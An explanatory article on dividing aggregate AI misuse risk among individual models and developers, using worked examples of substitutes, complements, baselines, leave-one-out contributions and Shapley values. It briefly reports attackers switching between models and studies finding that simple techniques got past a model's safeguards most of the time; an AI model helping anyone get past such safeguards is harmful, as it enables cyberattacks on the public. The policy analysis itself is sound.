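# Attributing aggregate AI misuse risk to individual models and developers

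## Why the risk from overlapping models is hard to divide

Attributing aggregate AI misuse risk means dividing the total harm that people could do with all available AI models among the individual models, or among the companies that developed them. Misuse here means deliberate acts, such as using a model to break into computer networks or to get further with a biological weapon. Regulators and developers want this division because most of their decisions concern one model at a time.

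Several models can often give an attacker much the same help, so when one becomes unavailable, the attacker turns to another and the risk barely changes. If all of them were unavailable, the attacker would clearly be worse off. The total risk can therefore be large even though removing any single model would barely reduce it.

Some attackers have made it easy to switch between AI tools. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described a China-linked espionage group that used a tool called CC Switch to query Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. The group used its AI tools to write custom attack scripts and targeted phishing messages. If Anthropic had shut the group out, the group would still have had Gemini and Codex, though they might not have worked as well.

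### Expected harm, uplift and safeguards

The quantity to divide is expected harm: the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes, for a stated period. If an outcome ω has probability p(ω) and causes damage h(ω), expected harm is

Σ p(ω) · h(ω),

where the sum runs over everything that could happen in, say, one year. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk in this way. It follows NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI framework combines the likelihood of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The measure puts likely nuisances and unlikely catastrophes on one scale: a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 units of damage counts the same as 10 units for certain. Anyone who thinks this undersells catastrophe can give the catastrophe a larger h.

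Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the damage done, that comes from using AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attackers the company caught using its models, describes uplift as how much more harm occurred with AI than without it, and looks for that difference in an operation's speed, scale and depth. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applied a risk model to nine cyberattack scenarios, distinguishes uplift in efficacy, volume and target. The paper recommends using its estimates to compare risks and see which way they move, which is a sensible limit for such estimates at present.

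A hypothetical case shows how uplift translates into expected harm. A criminal group attempts ten attacks a year, and each success does 20 units of damage. Without AI, 5% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10 units a year. With a model's help, 8% succeed, an uplift of three percentage points per attempt, and expected harm rises by 6 units to 16. If the model also saved the group enough time to make fifteen attempts, expected harm would reach 24 units, and a test that measured only success rates would miss 8 of the 14 units the model added.

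Developers try to limit uplift with safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and banning accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update led by Yoshua Bengio, describes layering safeguards so that the failure of one does limited damage. The same update reports that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half of the time. Developers sometimes add protection before they know how much uplift a model provides. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The added safeguards are evidence that the companies were uncertain about uplift, but only weak evidence of how large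 it was.

Safeguards work much less well for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to bypass its safeguards. The developer also has no accounts to ban. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), which summarises a later edition of the safety report, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

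Attackers choose models by how much help they actually get, so the division of risk depends on refusals as well as capability. A closed model may be the most capable on the market but still a poor choice for a criminal if it refuses most of their requests. A somewhat weaker open-weight model can then be more useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones by late 2025.

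### The harm function and its three shapes

To reason about overlap, an analyst needs to know the expected harm under every combination of models, including combinations that will never exist. The harm function v(S) gives the expected harm added when exactly the models in set S are available, with whatever safeguards they have. With no models available, no harm is added, so v(∅) = 0. For a single model X, v({X}) is its standalone contribution, the harm it would add if it were the only model available.

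The harm each model would add on its own does not determine how much they add together. Suppose model X alone would add 4 units of harm a year and model Y alone would add 5. Their combined harm depends on how attackers use them, and the harm function can take three basic shapes.

| Shape | X alone | Y alone | Both | Harm that disappears if X is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
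| Substitutes | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Complements | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

In the additive case, each attacker uses only one model. One gang has access only to model X, another only to model Y, and they have different victims. The total risk is then the sum of the risk from each model, so it is easy to divide. Something like this can happen when access depends on luck or theft. Anthropic describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that give software paid access to a model. Such an attacker uses whichever model the stolen keys give access to.

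Substitutes are models that can replace one another for an attacker, so together they add less risk than the sum of their standalone contributions. In the pure case, all attackers can reach both models and pick the better one, so v is the maximum of the standalone figures. X then adds nothing when Y is available, though it would add 4 units if Y were not.

Complementary models add more harm together than the sum of what each adds alone. X might be good at finding flaws in software and Y at writing code that exploits them, so an attacker with both can carry out attacks that neither model alone would make possible. Withdrawing X then removes 7 units of harm, and withdrawing Y removes 8. These add up to 15, more than the 12 units to be divided.

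One formula covers the additive case, pure substitutes and everything between them. Write h(a, i) for the harm that attacker a adds when using model i. If every attacker uses the single best model on offer, and different attackers do separate damage, then

v(S) = Σₐ max h(a, i), with the maximum taken over the models i in S.

The formula reduces to the sum of the models' standalone contributions when each attacker can use only one particular model, and to the largest of those contributions when all attackers rank the models in the same order. Real populations of attackers presumably fall between these cases, since some attackers will find one model easier to obtain or better suited to their language or target. The formula does not cover complements, where an attacker uses several models on one job.

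The condition about separate damage is easy to overlook because small risks nearly add up even without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control and notes that two such models could double the probability. If the two chances are independent, the exact figure is 1.99%, almost the same as their sum. With large probabilities, the total falls well short of the sum. In the forum debate *Marginal Risk is BS*, one participant suggests that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The reply gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause disaster. The total probability is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of them it is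 still 96%, so that developer adds 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Both examples cover more than misuse, but the same arithmetic applies whenever attackers who never switch models could each cause the same one-off disaster.

Evidence is growing that attackers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different models at different points in their work. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research and refine phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) gives the most elaborate example, in which the hackers' system chained together AI agents that ran on frontier models and locally hosted models. The system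 compared widely used software before and after each security fix, inferred the flaw behind the fix, drafted an attack and launched it.

However, two models are not complements just because an attacker uses them together. The attacker may give routine steps to the second model because it is cheap, and would lose little without it. Models can be substitutes even when combining them helps the attacker. If X and Y together added 6 units in the example above, the combination would beat Y's 5, but the two would still be substitutes because 6 is less than the sum of their separate contributions, 9. To show that models are complements, an analyst has to establish what the attacker could have done with each model alone, and cannot learn that from a record of what the attacker did.

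### Three models, 12 units

Models A, B and C come from three different developers. Alone, A would add 6 units of expected harm a year, B would add 9 and C would add 12. The figures are invented, but they fit the criminal group described earlier, which makes ten attempts a year at 20 units each: its success rate is 5% without AI, 8% with A, 9.5% with B and 11% with C. The group uses the best model available. That makes the three models pure substitutes, with this harm function:

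| Models available | Model the attackers use | Expected harm added, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| A | A | 6 |
| B | B | 9 |
| C | C | 12 |
| A and B | B | 9 |
| A and C | C | 12 |
| B and C | C | 12 |
| A, B and C | C | 12 |

With all three models available, the total added harm is 12 units, but the standalone contributions sum to 27. A regulator who measured each model in isolation and added up the results would overstate the total by a factor of more than two. The error would grow with every further model, even one that no attacker had a reason to use.

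Pure substitution is a simplification. Williams and colleagues examine when a company could weaken its protections against misuse without raising the total risk, given that an equally capable rival model is already less protected. Attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely. An attacker might stay with a famous model and never learn that an obscure one would have been more helpful. Ignorance of C would push the true total for A, B and C below 12, while gains from combining models would push it above 12.

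It is hard to attribute the damage from each attack to the model used, because investigators may be unable to identify that model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's script for bypassing two-factor login through a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker. The script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, and the analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped to produce it. They did not believe the model was Google's own Gemini, and they did not identify another. Fraud can make identification harder still. Anthropic found a group selling cheap access to Claude that secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model.

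Perfect records of use would not solve the problem either, because they describe only one row of the table and attribution depends on the other rows too. In the example, the records would show all 12 units coming from C and none from A or B, but without C the attackers would have used B and added 9 units anyway.

### What an attribution is for

Whether any of these numbers is right depends on what the attribution is for. It can be used to decide whether to release or restrict a model, to divide a fixed total, or to determine who is to blame or must pay.

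A decision to release or restrict a model depends on what the decision would change. If B and C stay available regardless, restricting A prevents no harm in the example, and A's standalone figure of 6 would mislead the decision-maker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, treating a model as adding minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models have to compare the risk with and without the model before release, because they cannot withdraw it afterwards.

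The same reasoning fails to account for the total. Suppose all three models had standalone contributions of 12. Each developer could truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would prevent no harm, and the reports would sum to zero even though attackers using the models still added 12 units of harm a year. A government that wanted the three developers to fund defences in proportion to the risk would need shares that add up to the total. One rule that produces such shares is the Shapley value, which averages the harm a model adds over every order in which the models could have been released. A regulator who sets limits for individual models faces a related problem, because every model can be within its limit while the total exceeds what society accepts.

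Blame depends on facts that the harm function leaves out, such as what a developer knew and which precautions it skipped. Williams and colleagues offer an analogy with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the fatal disease. Each company can point out that the worker would have fallen ill even without its negligence, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. This kind of blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, because finding one company at fault does not make the others less at fault. Compensation for the worker's loss does have a fixed total, so if all five companies must pay, someone has to decide how much each one owes.

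## Choosing a baseline and measuring marginal contribution

The harm a model adds depends on what attackers would have used without it. Model C, the strongest of the three in the running example, adds 12 units of harm a year to a world without AI, but only 3 to a world that already has model B. Risk analysts call the comparison world the baseline, and they have at least five to choose from.

Suppose C's developer is deciding whether to release it. A has been available since 2023, B came out recently, and a rival is about to release a model exactly as useful to attackers as C. The criminal group could also raise its success rate from 5% to 6% without any AI, by making full use of ordinary hacking software.

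| Baseline | What the group uses without C | Harm a year without C | Harm C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | The methods it has used so far | 10 | 12 |
| Existing non-AI tools | Ordinary hacking software, used well | 12 | 10 |
| Models available at a fixed past date (2023) | A | 16 | 6 |
| Models available today | B | 19 | 3 |
| Models expected soon | The rival's equal of C | 22 | 0 |

With C, the group succeeds in 11% of its attacks and does 22 units of damage a year, so the differences in the last column come entirely from the baseline.

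Risk modellers often use a world without AI as their baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the harm in each scenario first assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI, and then assuming that they all use it fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases the no-AI estimates on historical attack frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and has at least one expert review each scenario. This comparison removes every model at once, so it measures the combined contribution of all models rather than that of any one. Historical frequencies will also become less useful for the baseline because recent attack statistics already include AI-assisted attacks.

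Experiments more often compare a model with existing non-AI tools. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that studies of uplift in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons typically compare a model's output with what internet searches provide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly considers safety frameworks most valuable for risks where a model does more than replace existing tools that work about as well. This baseline can differ from the no-AI one because attackers do not always make good use of the tools they have. In the example, the group could have done 2 of C's 12 units of harm with ordinary software, but if it would never have learned to use that software, C adds all 12.

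A fixed past date provides a baseline that doesn't change as models improve. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) group it with the no-AI baseline as "pre-AI", meaning a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. Their "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Two developers with identical models could therefore accurately report different figures, such as 12 units and 3 units.

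Even "models available today" is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a company might or might not include its own earlier models in the baseline. If C's developer had also made B, counting B would give C a contribution of 3 units, while leaving it out would give 6. A company that counts its earlier models treats the risk they created as part of the baseline. The same paper recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

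### The debate over open models

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a dispute about open-weight models. An early policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to judge the risk of open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a six-step procedure. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk without open models, and the existing defences, then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, the ease of defending against the added risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions.

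Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good non-AI tools and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people because, although photo-editing software had long existed, open models adapted to a particular person had made the job much easier for non-experts.

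Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows several baselines, including hypothetical ones. An analyst can compare an open release with a release of the same model through a paid interface. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that this comparison account for how often a closed model's safeguards fail. They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against benefits and covers only known risks.

Later evidence has weakened the low estimate for cyberattacks, which explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100%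 of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. A month later, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) described the wave in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

A model's marginal contribution is still worth measuring, but it should be measured more than once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm an open-weight model will cause, because people can retrain it later. It recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new evaluation. It also finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

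### Leaving one model out

The most direct way to measure what a model contributes today is to imagine the world without it. Write N for the set of all available models. The leave-one-out contribution of model i is

v(N) − v(N without i),

the harm that would disappear if that model vanished and all the others stayed. In the running example v(N) is 12. Without A the group would carry on using C, so A's contribution is 12 − 12 = 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason. Without C the group would fall back on B, so C's contribution is 12 − 9 = 3.

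These contributions sum to 3 units, which leaves 9 of the 12 unassigned. Attackers could cause 6 of those 9 units with any of the three models and the other 3 with either B or C, so withdrawing a single model would prevent none of that harm. Withdrawing both B and C would reduce harm by 6 units, twice the sum of their separate contributions.

For two models, X and Y, simple algebra gives the size of the gap. Their leave-one-out contributions sum to 2v({X, Y}) − v({X}) − v({Y}), so the harm left unassigned is

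v({X}) + v({Y}) − v({X, Y}).

The sum of the models' standalone contributions is greater than their joint harm when the models are substitutes, equal to it when their harms are additive, and less than it when the models are complements.

With more models, leave-one-out contributions cannot sum to more than the total as long as the presence of other models never increases the harm a model adds. If we add the models one at a time, the increments sum to the total, v(N). Each increment is at least as large as that model's leave-one-out contribution, because a model adds least when all the others are already present. Adding A, B and C in that order gives increments of 6, 3 and 3, against leave-one-out contributions of 0, 0 and 3.

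Complements produce the opposite error. Suppose another model, P, is useless to attackers on its own (v({P}) = 0), a model Q alone adds 1 unit of harm (v({Q}) = 1), and the two together add 10 (v({P, Q}) = 10). Withdrawing P would remove 9 units and withdrawing Q would remove 10. These contributions sum to 19 units, though the total harm is 10, because the 9 units that require both models are counted once for each.

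A government that used these figures to charge developers for the harm would collect far too little from A, B and C and almost twice too much from P and Q. Each figure still correctly describes what would happen if that one model disappeared.

### Crediting models in order of release

A simple way to make the contributions add up is to measure them in order of release. A model's release-order contribution is the harm it added to what was already available when it came out. If A, B and C arrived in that order, A added 6 units, B added 9 − 6 = 3, and C added 12 − 9 = 3. The sum always equals the total, whatever the shape of the harm function, because each increment starts from the level the previous model reached.

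The drawback is that the same models can receive very different contributions if they arrive in a different order.

| Order of release | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| C first, then A and B in either order | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

C's contribution is 3 units if it is released last and 12 if it is released first, although attackers end up with the same three models either way. If regulation depended on this measure, C's developer would benefit from letting A and B go first. That might be a useful incentive if it delayed dangerous models, but a developer could also satisfy the rule by releasing a weaker model first. With complements, a model is assigned a larger contribution if it is released last. Q adds 10 units if it follows P, and P adds 9 if it follows Q.

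Release-order and leave-one-out contributions necessarily agree only for the newest model. When C joins A and B, it adds 3 units on either measure. If a rival then releases an equal model, C's leave-one-out contribution drops to 0, since attackers without C could use the new model just as well. C's release-order contribution stays at 3 because the new release doesn't change which models came before C.

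Release dates are also ambiguous, because a model can change after its release. If B's developer weakened B's safeguards after C came out, so that B alone would now add 14 units, the total would rise from 12 to 14. An analyst who used only original release dates couldn't attribute those 2 units to any release. A sensible fix is to treat a large change in safeguards or capability as a new release.

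### When the baseline moves

Comparing each new model with those already available raises the baseline whenever a more dangerous model is released. This moving-baseline problem lets many small increases add up to a large total. For example, a regulator might permit any release that adds no more than 3 units a year to the harm from existing models. If A is already on the market and causes 6 units a year, the regulator would permit B and C, then a model that raises the total to 15 units, then one that raises it to 18. Ten such releases after A would bring the total to 6 + 10 × 3 = 36 units a year without any developer breaking the rule.

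A percentage limit is worse over time because the increases compound. If each release may raise the existing total by a quarter, ten releases can take it from 6 units to 6 × 1.25¹⁰, or about 56. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. A percentage limit permits exponential growth at any steady pace of releases, while a fixed limit in units permits it only if the number of releases grows exponentially.

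A developer could also split one large step into several small ones. Going straight from A to C would add 6 units and fail the test, but releasing an intermediate version first would turn this into two permitted steps of 3. Alaga and Chen describe how each model can then appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and note that it can happen without bad faith, since each company may be right that its own addition is small.

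There is still a good case for a moving baseline, because it measures what one decision changes. If A and B stay available, blocking C prevents 3 units of harm a year, not 12. Williams and colleagues add that differences are usually easier to measure than totals. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them, but an evaluator can give two models the same tasks and see which one helps more without knowing the absolute probability of disaster.

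Other industries also use marginal comparisons. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This rule gets stricter as transport gets safer, whereas an AI baseline tends to loosen, because each more capable model raises the level of harm against which evaluators judge the next one. The transport rule also forbids even small increases in danger, which accumulate from model to model in the AI case.

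Another objection is that the least careful developer can set the baseline for everyone if companies may relax their safeguards to match a rival's, as some of their marginal-risk clauses allow. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A moving baseline can also mislead about a single decision, because it takes the behaviour of other developers as given. Suppose C's release would prompt a rival to release a 15-unit model it would otherwise have withheld. The decision to release C then raises the total from 9 units to 15, so it adds 6 units, not 3. A careful analyst would compare the future with C, including the rival's reaction, to the future without it. This is difficult, and the usual test of a new model against existing ones leaves out such reactions.

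The original post in *Marginal Risk is BS* goes further and objects to making marginal risk an official concept, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. That seems too strong. The marginal figure is the right one for predicting the effect of a single release, and it becomes dangerous when nobody tracks the total. A developer could report both, for example that C adds 3 units over existing models and brings the total to 12, but this requires a fixed baseline as well as the moving one. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

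### Harm brought forward in time

If a rival will soon offer the same capability, a release mainly changes when attackers get it. Take a capability that adds 12 units of harm a year, in a world where attackers have no other AI. A developer releases it four months before a rival would have done so. The release adds

12 × 4/12 = 4 units,

because from the fifth month onwards attackers would have had the capability anyway. If B were already available, the early release would add only 3 units a year for those four months, or 1 unit altogether.

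The release let attackers do 4 units of damage that they could not otherwise have done in those months. The developer therefore cannot claim that the release made no difference, but it did not add 12 units a year indefinitely.

The calculation is only as accurate as the forecast of the rival's release date. If the rival is equally likely to release in four months or in two years, the average lead is 14 months and the expected harm brought forward is 14 units. A developer who assumed four months would understate the harm by 10 units. Developers have a reason to believe that their rivals are close behind, because a shorter lead reduces the harm attributed to them.

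Such beliefs can also justify one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the systems they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If two developers have equal 12-unit models and each is convinced that the other will release within a month, each calculates that releasing its own adds 1 unit. If neither would have released without that expectation, their forecasts have led to 12 units a year that neither counts as its own. Whether "someone else would do it" excuses a developer morally is a separate question.

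The rate of harm can also change over time, because attackers take time to learn a new tool and defenders take time to repair the weaknesses it exposes. Anthropic initially gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete exploits. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable capabilities became openly available about five months later. If such repairs cut the harm from the later model from 12 units a year to 9, an early but restricted release could reduce total harm. An early release to everyone would give attackers the same months to use the model.

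### Open-weight models and irreversible release

The relevant baseline for a closed model is often the next open-weight model of equal ability, since attackers can run it without anyone monitoring or banning them. A closed model can bring harm forward by roughly the time between its release and the open-weight model's.

In the latest estimate, from 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the level of the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before the estimate. For the leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, the gap was 177 days. These numbers depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was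 only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The estimated lag of open-weight models is longer for hacking than for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was as capable at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

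A few months earlier, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a similar lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it only got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, and says the findings cannot be extended to other capabilities. Four to seven months is therefore a better working figure for cyber misuse than Raschka's three, and biological misuse needs a separate estimate.

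At 12 units of harm a year, a closed model released four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent brings forward 4 to 7 units if its safeguards do nothing, and none if they work perfectly. In the latter case, the open-weight model adds the full 12 units a year, even though it arrives months later.

An open-weight model can also add harm by being cheaper than existing models, even if it is no more capable. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker on a fixed budget could make over forty times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

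Open release changes the calculation further because nobody can undo it. Suppose a developer learns two months after release that its model adds 12 units of harm a year, much more than expected. The developer can withdraw a closed model at that point, after it has added 2 units, but an open-weight model will keep adding harm until an equal open-weight rival is released. The total is 4 units if the rival arrives four months after the original release, and 24 if it takes two years.

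Irreversibility therefore matters most when a model is well ahead of what attackers could otherwise get. This supports the recommendation in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the closed frontier. The lag between closed and open models is not enough to estimate how long an open-weight model will go unmatched, because the relevant rival is another open-weight model. Raschka's figures suggest that the best Chinese open-weight model leads the best US one by about three months, but this lead is measured along the closed models' timeline and does not predict when the US model's successor will catch up.

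An open-weight release also limits how far later policy can reduce harm. While A, B and C are all closed, a government could bring the added harm back to zero by getting all three developers to withdraw them. Once C's weights are public, restricting A and B cannot bring the added harm below 12 units a year, unless better defences make C less useful. Any later developer with a model no better than C can then truthfully report that its model adds no harm. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects using a developer's previous model as the baseline for a new open-weight model, and calls this practice a "slippery slope".

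## Dividing the whole total with the Shapley value

Contributions measured in release order sum to the total harm, but they depend on when each model was released. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, removes that dependence by averaging each model's contribution over every possible order.

| Order of release | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 3 |
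| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The averages sum to 12 because the contributions in each row sum to 12. If developers funded defences in proportion to these shares, C's developer would pay for a little over half and A's developer for a sixth, whatever the real release dates were.

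### The formula and its axioms

Ten models could come out in more than 3.6 million orders, but the harm a model adds depends only on which models came before it. Grouping the orders by that set gives Shapley's formula for the share of model i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of models, and the sum runs over every set S of models that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the models in S come before i. Those models can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the models after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is the harm that i adds to S.

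For C, no model comes before it in a third of the orders, only A in a sixth, only B in a sixth, and both in a third. Its share is therefore

12/3 + 6/6 + 3/6 + 3/3 = 6.5.

C's standalone contribution (12) and its leave-one-out contribution (3) both appear in this sum, each with a weight of one third.

The formula also works for complements. In the earlier example, P alone adds nothing, Q alone adds 1 unit and the two together add 10. P's share is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 and Q's is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, which sum to 10 rather than 19.

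Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total harm.
- Symmetry: two models that add the same harm to every set of other models have equal shares.
- Null player: a model that adds no harm to any set has a share of zero.
- Additivity: if the total is the sum of two kinds of harm, each model's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

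The null-player axiom assigns a zero share only to a developer that adds nothing, whichever other developers are in the market. A adds nothing to a market that already has B and C, but it would add 6 units on its own, so it isn't a null player.

Additivity lets one team divide the harm from cyberattacks and another divide the harm from biological attacks, and then the results can be added up. This is convenient, but additivity is harder to defend as a principle of fairness. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that a different condition can replace both additivity and the null-player axiom. Under this condition, a model's share must not fall if circumstances change so that it adds at least as much harm as before to every set of other models. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies this condition along with efficiency and symmetry.

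Young's condition also guarantees that if new safeguards reduce what a developer's model adds to every set, the developer's share will not rise. But a competitor's safeguards can raise it. If B's developer cut B's standalone harm from 9 units to 6, attackers would still use C and the total would stay at 12. B's share would fall to 2 and C's would rise to 8, because C would now be 6 units more harmful than the next model instead of 3. C's developer would probably object to getting a larger share because a competitor had improved its safeguards.

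### Sharing the harm layer by layer

When attackers always use the best model available, an analyst can find the shares without working through every order in which the models could be added. The method comes from a 1973 study by Littlechild and Owen of how to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths. The cost depends only on the longest runway needed, just as the harm here depends only on the model most useful to attackers. In the Shapley solution, all landings split the cost of the shortest runway equally, all landings except those by the smallest aircraft split the cost of the first extension, and so on.

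The 12 units of harm divide into layers in the same way:

| Layer of harm | Size | Models that reach it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 6 | A, B, C | 2 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | B, C | 1.5 |
| 9 to 12 | 3 | C | 3 |

A's share is 2, B's is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and C's is 2 + 1.5 + 3 = 6.5.

This follows directly from the axioms. Attackers can do the harm in a layer as soon as they have any one of the models that reach it. Those models are interchangeable for that layer, so by symmetry they have equal shares, and the others have none because they are null players. Efficiency fixes the sum for each layer, and additivity allows the analyst to add the layers together. If the standalone contributions from smallest to largest are h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, and h₀ = 0, the share of model i is

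φᵢ = Σ (hₖ − hₖ₋₁) / (n − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to i.

The method still works when attackers prefer different models, provided that the attackers do separate damage. Suppose a second gang would do 3 units of harm with B or C but 7 with A, which handles its language better. Any of the three models would enable the first 3 units, so each gets 1, and A also gets the other 4. Adding these shares to the earlier ones gives A 7, B 4.5 and C 7.5, out of a total of 19.

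*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies a problem with the same mathematics, in which each customer uses the open facility that suits them best. Its method sorts the facilities separately for each customer. With 20 facilities, this took about a hundredth of a second, while a program that checked every combination took more than nine minutes. With 100 facilities, the sorting method took less than a quarter of a second.

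The shortcut fails for complements, and the number of sets then becomes a problem because 20 models form over a million. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which proposes a way to pay people who sell training data, instead averages over a random sample of orders. By its error bound, about 15,000 random orders of 20 models would be enough to estimate every share with an error of at most 5% of the total, with 95% confidence. Computing time therefore need not be an obstacle, but the analyst still has to know how much harm each sampled combination would allow.

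### Copies of the same model

Suppose C's developer releases an identical model, C′, under another name. Attackers gain nothing and the total stays at 12, but one more model now reaches each layer. Four models split the first 6 units (1.5 each), three split the next 3 (1 each), and C and C′ split the last 3 (1.5 each).

| | A | B | C | C′ | C's developer in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | – | 6.5 |
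| After the copy | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

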